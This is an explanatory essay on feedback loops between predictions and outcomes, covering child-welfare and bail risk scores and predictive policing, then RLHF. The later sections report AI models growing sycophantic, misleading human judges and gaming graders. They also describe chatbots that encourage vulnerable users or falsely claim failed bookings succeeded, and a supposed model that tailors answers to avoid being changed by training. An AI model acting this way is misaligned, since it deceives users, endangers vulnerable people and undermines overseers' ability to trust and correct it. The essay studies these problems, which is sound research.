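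Repeating a rating question is easy, but it detects only some errors. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look perfectly consistent, even if the developer meant something else. Finding that kind of error requires asking raters how they understood the question. If they understood it as intended and still disagree about a contested moral issue, there may be no outcome to check their answers against.

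## What happens when the prediction influences the reaction

Researchers can check a prediction against later hospital records and crime surveys, but if officials use the prediction in the meantime, they can change the outcome. A high score can lead to an investigation and then to the child's removal from home, as predicted, or to help that makes removal unnecessary.

A score can help cause the reaction it predicts and still do good. For example, a county might remove children because of the score, and those children might really have been in danger. Researchers therefore have to establish separately whether a score influences the reaction and whether people are better off because of it.

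### Outcomes that only an investigation reveals

Even before an agency has a score, its own decisions determine which outcomes it can see. When Vaithianathan and colleagues built the second version of the Allegheny tool, they had to leave out 36,410 of their 82,211 records (44%) because the county had not investigated those cases, and nobody knows whether an investigation would have led to a removal. The county also records whether the investigator substantiated the allegation and whether the family was offered services, but using either as the label would not have helped because, as *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) points out, both also depend on an investigation.

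In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain what a model learns from such data. The developer wants P(Y = 1 | X), the chance of the outcome given a family's records, but a model trained on these data estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance given the records and a screener's decision to investigate. The two are equal only if, among families with the same records, the screener's decision is unrelated to the outcome. But screeners also base their decisions on what the caller tells them.

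Suppose that 100 referrals concern families with identical records. In 40 of them the caller is alarmed, and an investigation would lead to a child being removed 20% of the time. In the other 60 the figure is 5%. Investigating all 100 would lead to 8 + 3 = 11 removals. If screeners investigate only the 40 referrals with alarmed callers, the model learns a risk of 20% for every family with those records. Suppose that a second kind of family has the same mix of referrals, but screeners investigate all of them. The model learns a risk of 11% for these families, so it scores them lower than the first kind, although both kinds are equally likely to have a child removed if investigated.

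A common correction gives extra weight to investigated cases that resemble the uninvestigated ones. This fails if officials' decisions leave some kinds of case with no observed outcomes. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release, so there may be no released defendants of that kind to weight.

De-Arteaga and colleagues examined how serious the problem was in Allegheny by training one model to predict whether a screener would investigate a referral and another to predict removal among investigated referrals. The removal model also predicted a fairly low risk for referrals that screeners were very likely to turn away, although its training data included few like them. It did much worse on partly simulated data, in which screeners investigated only the referrals that the first model gave at least a 90% chance of investigation.

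The result on the real data is reassuring, but it shows only that the model and the screeners agree, and both could overlook the same children. As a remedy, De-Arteaga and colleagues propose treating the cases that screeners almost never investigate as cases without a removal, which has a similar weakness because it assumes that experts are right whenever they are consistent. They leave shared biases among screeners to future work.

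Courts have the same gap in their data on the defendants they detain. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) add in *It's COMPASlicated* that the gap can reappear after release. If officials return someone to jail for breaking a parole rule, that person can no longer be rearrested outside, and the data may count the case as a success.

### Stable predictions and good ones

Selective labels can arise without any model, but once officials use one, its predictions also affect the new data. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank charges a higher interest rate to an applicant it considers likely to default, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Acting on a prediction can also make it wrong, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes.

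Developers usually notice performativity as a change in the data and respond by retraining the model. If they keep doing so, the model may stop changing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*. Let θ stand for the model's settings, D(θ) for the data that result from using it, and ℓ for its error on a case. A stable model θₛ is the value of θ that minimises

the average of ℓ(θ) over D(θₛ),

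so it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. As *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains, those data cannot refute it. A *performatively optimal* model instead minimises

the average of ℓ(θ) over D(θ),

which takes into account that a different model would have produced different data.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. The same arithmetic applies to an invented case with two kinds of family. Without a model, a reaction would follow 60% of referrals for the first kind of family and 40% for the second. For every 10 points the model's prediction is above or below 50%, the true chance moves 3 points in the same direction. The table gives the figures for the first kind, and those for the second are their mirror image.

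| Model | Predicted chance | Actual chance once officials use the model | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to data from before its use | 60% | 63% | 0.234 |
| Retrained once | 63% | 63.9% | 0.231 |
| Stable | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| Optimal | 75% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

The stable model's predictions exactly match the true chances that result from using it. The optimal model's predictions are more extreme than the chances that result from using it, but its error is smaller because it pushes those chances further from 50%, and events that are nearly certain to happen or not to happen are easier to predict.

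Neither model is good in the sense that matters to a family. Suppose the two kinds of family are in equal danger, and the original 20-point gap came only from how closely the agency watched them. Retraining would widen this unwarranted gap to about 29 points, and the optimal model would widen it to 35. The stable model would still be perfectly calibrated against later removals. "Optimal" here means only that the model predicts the reaction accurately, which a model can do by causing the reaction it predicts.

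Stability does not guarantee accuracy. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples where a stable model is arbitrarily worse than the optimal one, and where methods that search for stability arrive at the least accurate model. Retraining may also never settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if small changes to the model cause only small enough changes in the data, and if the error function is smooth and curves upwards strongly enough in every direction. In the example above, each retraining moves the prediction only 30% as far as the one before, so the prediction soon settles.

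### Patrols that follow recorded crime

Policing can produce a feedback loop with a more harmful result. Some police forces use software to predict where crime will occur, send officers there, and add the crimes the officers find to the data for the next prediction. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop as an urn of coloured balls.

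A police force has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for each crime on record in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the force draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the force adds another ball of the same colour.

Suppose first that crime is equally common in both areas. The share of patrols that A receives will eventually settle at a random level that depends on the balls in the urn at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. If it starts with six red balls and four black, A will receive 60% of patrols on average. The force never learns that the areas have equal crime, because it finds more crime wherever it has sent the officer more often.

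Now suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. In the long run, nearly every patrol goes to B, because each crime found makes later patrols to the same place more likely, and the small difference between A and B compounds. Ensign and colleagues think patrols should be in proportion to crime, which would give A about 48% of them.

Crimes that residents report make the loop weaker, because people can call the police about an area where no officer is on patrol. Ensign and colleagues derive a formula for an urn that combines both sources. If residents' reports match the true crime rates of 10% and 11%, the formula gives these results:

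| Weight of residents' reports in the data | Long-run share of patrols in A |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 48% |

In this example, a moderate weight on reports removes most of the distortion, but never all of it. The example also makes the optimistic assumption that people in both areas are equally willing to call the police. Reports may carry little weight for drug crimes, which have no victim to report them. Ensign and colleagues describe an earlier simulation in which Lum and Isaac applied PredPol, a commercial system, to drug crime in Oakland, California. The system kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved far from the estimated rates of drug use.

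The urn model fails because it counts the crimes officers find but not their visits. Crimes per visit would stay at 10% and 11% however the force divided its time. Ensign and colleagues show that a force can prevent the runaway loop by adjusting the data before they enter the system, without changing the software. But no adjustment can recover the crime rate of an area that police have stopped visiting and whose residents do not call them.

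### Can a hidden score make itself true?

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services said in 2019 that neither investigators nor courts could see its score. Rittenhouse and colleagues add that screeners work in a central office and investigators in regional ones, so the two groups have little chance to talk. This rules out the most direct way the score could be self-fulfilling, in which an investigator or judge sees a 20 and expects the worst.

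The score could still affect the outcome by influencing the screener's decision. Under the first version of the tool, the county investigated 61% of the referrals with a "mandatory" score and 31% of those with a low score. The score did not cause all of that difference, since screeners could read many of the same records, but it had some influence. The second version increased that influence. Under the new rules, 24% of referrals went to investigation by default, and a supervisor who disagreed had to justify the override in writing.

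There is also direct evidence that the hidden score affects removals. Before the county introduced the tool, referrals involving Black children were 3.7 percentage points more likely than those involving White children to lead to a removal within three months. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the tool cut this gap by 1.9 points, or about half. The estimate was similar but less certain when the comparison group was referrals that state law requires the county to investigate. Because nobody who decided on removals had seen a score, Rittenhouse and colleagues conclude that the tool must have changed which families the county investigated. Hiding the score from investigators therefore does not stop it from influencing the reaction it predicts.

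How much this distorts the model depends on how developers use the data. Suppose investigations lead to removal 10% of the time in each of two groups of families but, because of the families' scores, the county investigates 61% of referrals about the first group and 31% of those about the second. Removals then follow 6.1% of referrals in the first group and 3.1% in the second, so a model trained on all referrals would learn that the first group is twice as risky. The second version of Allegheny's tool avoids this mistake because its developers trained it only on investigated referrals, where the rate in this example is 10% for both groups. This is like counting crimes per visit. The restriction leaves the model without outcomes for the families the county turned away, but it also blocks the simplest feedback loop, in which high scores lead to more investigations, and the resulting removals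 make the scores look correct.

Some feedback can still occur because the two-year label includes removals that follow a later referral. If half of the families that keep their children after the first investigation receive another referral, and the county again investigates 61% and 31% of them, the two-year removal rates become 12.7% and 11.4%. This gap is much smaller than that between 6.1% and 3.1%, but the scores cause all of it. An investigation also adds to a family's child welfare history, which the model uses as an input. A high score can therefore contribute to another high score at the next referral, even if the investigator finds nothing wrong.

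None of this can have affected the labels for the second version, because its developers followed the children only until 31 July 2016 and the county began using the first version that August. Feedback becomes a risk when developers retrain a model on records from after its introduction. Screeners may reduce this feedback by using their own judgement. A technical fault once caused Allegheny's system to show some incorrect scores, and Rittenhouse and colleagues report that screeners were less likely to follow these scores.

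### A trial that measured injuries

The best evidence on whether a score helps children comes from Grimon and Mills's trial in Colorado, which ran for 17 months from November 2020. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which referrals to investigate. The first time a family came up, a computer randomly assigned its score to be shown to the team or hidden, and that assignment stayed the same if someone reported the family again. The trial covered 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. The investigators who visited families had no access to the score.

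Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, which the agency had not produced. They started counting 30 days after a child entered the trial, because an investigator may send a child to a doctor for an old problem, and that visit would look like new harm.

The 21% reduction in admissions for injuries was 29% in an earlier draft, so the size of the effect depends somewhat on the analysis. The main result is for an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, including injuries, self-harm and emergencies that ordinary care could have prevented. The index fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), meaning a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time if the score had no effect.

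That is only just inside the usual threshold. Grimon and Mills had chosen the six measures in advance, but not the method of combining them. The share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell much more sharply, by about 60%, but Grimon and Mills had not registered that comparison in advance either. The trial is good evidence that the tool prevented some harm, and a second trial with hospital outcomes would be worthwhile.

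The teams consulted the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could. They investigated more of the children who later turned out to have been harmed and fewer of those in better health, but they did not investigate more families overall or more of the children with high scores. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score saved the teams from searching through a family's history and let them consider how the new allegation fitted that history. Grimon and Mills estimate that investigating strictly by score would have produced worse results than the teams achieved.

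### Evaluations that measured other reactions

The other child welfare evaluations measure success by what agencies or members of the public did next. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial of similar size in Northampton County, with 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors used the score to decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. When supervisors could see the score, more of the children with the highest predicted risk entered foster care or received services, and little changed for children with lower scores. Later referrals for maltreatment fell, and there was no evidence that racial disparities grew.

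The score clearly changed the reaction in this trial. If a tool predicts removal and also causes more removals among the children it rates highest, its measured accuracy will improve even if its scores contain no new information about them. The fall in later referrals is better evidence of benefit, because one would expect a rise if the extra attention had only led people to report the same families more. But a new referral is also a reaction, and part of the fall could be automatic, since neighbours and teachers have less reason to report parents while their child is in foster care.

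Rittenhouse and colleagues found fewer missed cases, meaning referrals that were screened out but soon followed by a child's removal from home, after Allegheny introduced its tool. Missed cases fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of referrals involving White children and from 3.0% to 2.7% of those involving Black children. Needless investigations also fell. Investigating more families would reduce missed cases but normally increase needless investigations, so the fall in both suggests that screeners got better at predicting how the system would respond.

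Among the referrals with the highest scores, needless investigations became more common if "needless" means that no removal followed, but less common if it means that the investigator substantiated nothing. Both calculations cover the same families and investigations, and without an outside measure of harm, we cannot tell from the data which one better describes what happened to them.

The county also commissioned Stanford University to evaluate the tool. The summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023), compares children referred before the county adopted the tool with children referred between October 2019 and March 2021. Investigated children in the later group were less likely to have another referral or a removal within six months, although re-referrals did not fall among those with the highest scores. Re-referrals rose among children whose referrals the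 county must always investigate, so a general decline in reporting does not easily explain the result. But the later period includes the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the county changed other policies in the meantime.

The two Allegheny studies interpret removals in opposite ways. Rittenhouse and colleagues treat a removal soon after an investigation as a sign that the county was right to investigate, while the Stanford team treats a removal in the following months as a sign that the investigation did not solve the family's problems. Both readings are sensible, but together they allow almost any change in removals to count as an improvement.

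In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a county in the western United States where teams could see the score only in the morning because of a technical limitation. Access to the score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk referrals and moved some families to a less formal assessment, but these effects faded. The figures on later referrals conflict. One analysis links use of the tool to a 3-point fall in the chance of another referral within two years, while in another comparison 56% of children were referred again when teams had used it and 51% when they had not. Teams chose whether to consult the score, so neither figure isolates its effect. The study mainly shows that a score can have little influence, even on the reaction it predicts, if busy people stop paying attention to it.

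Trials of bail scores have no equivalent of the hospital record. Imai and colleagues (2023) ran a trial with a single judge and measured new arrests, which are hard to interpret because the judge's decision affects whether an arrest can happen. Suppose that 100 defendants each have a 20% chance of a new arrest if released. A judge who detains 20 of them can expect 16 arrests, and one who detains 30 can expect 14. A score that only made the judge stricter would therefore reduce arrests, even if the judge chose the extra ten defendants at random. Researchers have to weigh arrests against the number of people in jail, and arrest counts still leave out every offence that the police missed. The judge may also disregard the score, as Bao and colleagues say many judges do even where their jurisdiction has set out to reduce the jail population.

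### What a useful score reveals about its target

In the Colorado trial, the evidence about the target comes from the control group, where no team saw the scores, so the scores could not have influenced anyone. Children in that group with higher scores later had more of the hospital visits associated with maltreatment. The model, trained on removals, had therefore learned something about harm. This result supports what the hospital validation studies found but, like those studies, misses neglect that leaves no medical record.

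The reduction in injury admissions is much weaker evidence that removal was the right thing to predict, because the teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. If the score helped mainly by summarising a long history, a score trained on a different label, or a well-designed summary with no prediction, might have helped as much.

To test the choice of target, researchers would have to compare scores trained on different targets. An agency could randomly assign teams to see either a score trained on removals or one trained on, say, hospital injuries, and then follow all the children through health records. Instead, each of these evaluations compared having a score with not having one, or having more access to the score with having less.

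The choice of target matters more where people follow the score more closely. In Colorado, consulting the score was voluntary and no score triggered an investigation. In Allegheny, the county investigates a family with a high score unless a supervisor objects, and Rittenhouse and colleagues think this default accounts for much of the tool's effect on racial disparities. They warn against assuming that their results will hold elsewhere, and the same caution applies to defending Allegheny's default with the Colorado trial. Rittenhouse and other researchers are now studying children whose scores are close to the threshold for the default. Families just above and just below it should be similar except in how likely the county is to investigate them, so comparing their children's later injuries would show whether the investigations triggered by the score protect children.

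## What happens when a system is trained to raise the predicted reaction

Families and defendants have little power to lower their risk scores. A family could avoid county services and so leave fewer new records, but it can't erase the old ones, and a defendant can't undo an earlier conviction. RLHF trains a language model to raise its own scores. Whether its answers get better depends on what the high-scoring answers have in common.

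### How training changes the mix of answers

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what this adjustment does to a trait such as agreeing with a user's mistake. Let π₀(y | x) be the probability that the model gives answer *y* to prompt *x* before this stage. RLHF looks for the probabilities with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from π₀. The exact solution is

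π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(βr(x, y)) / Z(x),

where r is the reward and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 100%. The number β measures how hard training pushes, and a weaker penalty means a larger β. Training therefore multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr) and rescales. Real training algorithms only approximate this.

Suppose a user states a mistaken belief. Before training, 30% of the model's answers agree with it and 70% correct it. The reward model gives every agreeing answer 1.5 and every correcting answer 1.0. This 0.5-point difference multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.5β), which is 2.7 when β is 2 and 7.4 when β is 4. The last column of the table swaps the two rewards.

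| β | Share of answers that agree | Share that agree if correcting answers score higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 54% | 14% |
| 4 | 76% | 5% |
| 8 | 96% | 1% |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of half a point means raters choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time. So a fairly mild preference among raters can produce a model that nearly always agrees.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version. If g is 1 for answers with some trait and 0 for the rest, training changes the trait's share by

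Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z,

with the covariance taken over the answers the model gave before training. A trait grows exactly when it covaries positively with the weight e^(βr). In the example at β = 2, the covariance is 2.67 and Z is 11.2, which gives the rise of 24 points from 30% to 54%. The formula also implies that training can't amplify a trait the model never shows. If only 1% of answers had agreed at the start, the same rewards would have raised agreement to about 3%.

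Because e^(βr) grows steeply with r, a few very high scores can outweigh a low average. Suppose all correcting answers score 1.0, nine in ten agreeing answers score 0.5, and the tenth, which flatters the user skilfully, scores 2.0. Agreeing answers then average only 0.65. At β = 1, agreement falls from 30% to 26%, so a developer who tested the model after light training would see sycophancy going down. But agreement is 31% at β = 2 and 71% at β = 4.

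The same arithmetic explains why RLHF can work so well. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, also treats RLHF as exponential reweighting and shows that it raises quality when the reward is stable and matches what people need. When the reward is wrong, the reweighting can amplify the error.

### What raters have to prefer

Differences in reward come from the raters, so Shapira and colleagues ask which preferences would make a reward model favour agreement. For a prompt that contains a mistake, they consider every pair made up of one agreeing and one correcting answer. If P is the chance that raters choose the agreeing answer, their measure of bias is

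B = the average over these pairs of log[P / (1 − P)].

If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model trained on unlimited data gives agreeing answers the higher average reward exactly when B is positive. If the choices fit less well, B guarantees the higher reward only when it exceeds a margin that grows with the misfit.

Light training can reduce agreement even when raters choose it in most comparisons. Suppose one agreeing answer competes with five correcting ones. Raters prefer it to four of them 65% of the time, but to the fifth, which is excellent, only 2% of the time. Overall they choose agreement in 52% of comparisons, yet B is about −0.28, so light training would reduce agreement.

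B also covers only prompts in which the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found an overall preference for agreeable answers in two datasets, but some of that preference was for agreement with users who were right, so it doesn't show whether the condition holds.

Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if raters share the mistake, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. If this is correct, a chatbot's thumbs-up button is a riskier source of labels than an independent rater.

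To measure how often publicly available reward models favour agreement, researchers took factual questions and either added a user's wrong suggestion or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it, and the reward models scored all 128. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the rewards favoured agreement and fell on the others.

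The second result is close to mathematically guaranteed. The first is more informative and partly good news, because the reward models scored truthful answers higher on most prompts. However, the researchers had told the model which side to take, and it might answer differently without that instruction.

### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also calculate the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing agreement with mistakes. The developer subtracts

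λ = (1/β) · log(m₁ / m₀)

from the reward of every agreeing answer, where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) over agreeing and correcting answers. If λ comes out negative, no penalty is necessary. In the first example λ is 0.5 at every β, which cancels the lead and leaves agreement at 30%. In the example with skilful flattery it is 0.03 at β = 2 and 0.43 at β = 4.

They prove that, among ways to keep agreement from rising, this penalty stays closest to the ordinary RLHF result. They did not test it, though they cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy. The developer has to know which prompts contain a mistake and which answers endorse it, and the model may then learn to exploit the errors of whatever detects agreement. The rubric-based rewards of Gaebler and colleagues depend on a grader in a similar way. The penalty also does not reduce existing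 sycophancy, so a model that endorsed 30% of mistakes at the start would still endorse 30%.

### When the reward model stops predicting the rater

These calculations assume that the reward model has learned the raters' preferences perfectly. In practice it makes mistakes, so training can exploit both the gap between the predicted reaction and the rater's actual reaction, and the gap between the actual reaction and the underlying outcome.

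*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a study from OpenAI, measured the first gap. Human ratings were too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, most of which they used to fit smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised a language model against each proxy. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

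They describe the gold score, R, by the distance *d* that the language model has moved from its starting point. This distance is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. They found

R = d(a − c·d) when choosing the best of *n* answers, and

R = d(a − c·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and c depend on the method and the reward model. Under the first formula the gold score peaks at d = a/2c and is back to its starting value at twice that distance. Under the second, the whole gain is gone at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The researchers chose the first formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then held for up to 60,000.

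Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model acted like stopping early and did not raise the gold score at a given distance from that model. Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings.

Ordinary random error can't explain the fall. If a proxy's reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, the expected gold reward rises by a fixed fraction of any rise in the proxy:

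variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise).

If the noise has a quarter of the gold reward's variance, 80% of every gain in predicted reward is a gain in gold reward, however far training goes. A decline in gold reward therefore points to systematic errors, or to noise with more extreme values than this calculation assumes. The gold model had learned from human ratings, so the experiment shows training drifting away from a simulated rater, but it can't show whether that rater was right.

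The problem has persisted in models newer than those in that experiment. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the finding to methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements to stand in for quality. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) tested a method that hedges against errors in the reward model. Its gold reward peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 and 1.20 for two standard algorithms. A more pessimistic method, which plans for the worst plausible reward, reached 0.79. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the effect of the amount of preference data, though a developer would want one when deciding how far to train.

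### Higher approval without more correct answers

Studying the second gap requires real people and a task with known answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used both. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. People had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and they earned more for correct judgements.

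The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes in Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model. They noticed that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

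| Change after RLHF | Questions, specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Judgements that were wrong | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, its invented evidence was more convincing, and its programs were harder to read. One program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's version, but passed every test the human judge wrote. Judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain their errors. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, it improved, and wrong outputs misled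 people far less often.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code for the question task. The code cut the texts so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models were not given the texts, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full texts, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer language model and the shortened texts, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

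They repeated only that one setting and did not rerun the human study, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. But their criticism greatly weakens the question-answering result as evidence about normal RLHF. That result still shows that a model trained to sound right can fool people when neither it nor its reward model can identify the right answer. The programming result is stronger, although the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. That experiment used a reward designed to imitate people's checking rather than a reward model fitted to their preferences.

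### Users who are easier to please

A paid rater usually judges answers to someone else's prompt. The model has no information about who the rater will be, so it can learn to exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. When the user gives the rating, the conversation may contain clues about what that person will reward.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users described a problem, such as a temptation to take drugs, as they might to a therapist. Most users rewarded sound advice, but some rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged only them.

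An invented example shows why targeting vulnerable users increases approval. Out of 1,000 users, 20 are vulnerable. Sound advice gets a thumbs-up from 70% of ordinary users and 30% of vulnerable ones, while encouragement gets one from 10% of ordinary users and 90% of vulnerable ones.

| Policy | Thumbs-up from 980 ordinary users | Thumbs-up from 20 vulnerable users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 686 | 6 | 692 |
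| Encouragement for everyone | 98 | 18 | 116 |
| Encouragement for vulnerable users only | 686 | 18 | 704 |

The covariance formula applies to each prompt separately, so harmful encouragement can grow in conversations with vulnerable users and shrink in all others. The average over all users would barely change. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as before training.

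Attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data did little, even at 75% of the training data. Removing conversations that another AI model classified as harmful helped in some settings. In a booking task, the chatbot had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. Filtering stopped these false claims, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking.

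Language models played all the users, and Williams and colleagues concede that the simulated feedback is unrealistic in some settings. They argue that the result still matters if a small minority of real users would behave this way. The study can't show how large that minority is, or how well a chatbot would recognise those users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A real case followed on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened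 the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in the reward weights can have a large effect. Suppose the main reward favours correcting a user's mistake by 0.5 points and the thumbs reward favours agreeing by 1 point. If the thumbs reward has 30% of the weight, correcting leads by 0.05. At 40%, agreeing leads by 0.10. If the model starts at 30% agreement and is trained with β = 4, this change raises its final agreement from 26% to 39%. With β = 40, final agreement rises from 5% to 96%. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves more generally that when two behaviours earn nearly equal rewards, a tiny change in reward can abruptly change which one is optimal. Training that preserves some randomness makes the switch gradual.

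OpenAI's checks before the release failed for a related reason. The model did well in general tests and in a trial with a small number of users. But the trial measured users' approval, which was also part of what OpenAI had trained on, so it was unlikely to show that approval had become a poor guide. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage, and it released the update because users seemed to like it. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Delayed ratings, like those in the hindsight experiments, address that part of the problem.

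The case is good evidence that user approval can mislead a developer at full scale. It is weaker evidence about how much the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, since OpenAI changed several things at once and published no experiment separating their effects.

### Models that reason about the grader

Reweighting favours flattery even if the model is not aware that it is being graded or why flattery scores well. By late 2026, however, developers were also studying models that show signs of being aware that they are being graded during training.

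Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report on the model's testing, has a section on grader awareness that the model does not put into words. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing the later card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports that on coding tasks with a high risk of the model gaming its grader, about 24% of training episodes showed hidden awareness of grading, and the model actively exploited it in 6%. Since these tasks were especially easy to game, the figures are weak evidence about training in general. Overall, Anthropic judged in the later card that the risk from misalignment remained low.

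Suppose a model works out during training that its grader expects a certain answer, but its own reasoning shows that answer to be wrong. It might give the expected answer just to score well. It might also reason that a low score would lead training to change its behaviour, and give the expected answer to prevent this.

A developer can't be sure that such reasoning caused the answer. Williams and colleagues found that their chatbots' written reasoning tended to justify whatever training had rewarded. But if a model does choose answers to suit the grader, the developer learns less from a high score, and the model may adapt to a new grader without further training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as learning to treat the evaluator as something separate from the task, and argues that the habit can carry over from harmless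 shortcuts to deception.

### Tasks with an automatic check

Training on predicted approval doesn't have to make a model worse. InstructGPT became more truthful as well as better liked, and the reward favored correction on most prompts in Shapira and colleagues' experiment. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) conclude from a review of 373 studies that sycophancy varies with the task, the preference data and the training method. Developers should therefore measure the size of the gap for each method, and a result for one reward model may not hold for another. They can also change the training method, as MONA does by removing the incentive to influence later rewards.

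Some tasks don't need a rater. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, so it essentially never rejects a valid proof or accepts an invalid one. Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement is the one people care about. If a reward of this kind favours bad answers, Shapira and colleagues attribute the fault to the specification rather than to anyone's preferences.

Unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs, are less complete. Suppose every correct program passes the tests, and so do 5% of incorrect ones. If 20% of a model's programs are correct, then 200 correct and 40 incorrect programs pass out of every 1,000. Training the model to write only the kinds of programs that pass would raise its success rate from 20% to 83%. On a harder problem, where only 1% of its programs are correct, about 10 correct and 50 incorrect ones would pass, and the same training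 would raise the success rate to only 17%. Most of the programs rewarded by the same tests would then be wrong. Wen and colleagues' programming model, which had to pass just two easy tests, is an example of this.

Wang, Tian and colleagues add that checking only the final answer, and not how the model reached it, also rewards lucky guesses with invented explanations. This matters little if the user needs only the number, but a student who wants to learn the method needs a correct explanation. No automatic check exists for advice, essays and contested moral questions, so developers still depend on people's judgements or on AI graders that may share people's biases.

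### Officials who act on a measure

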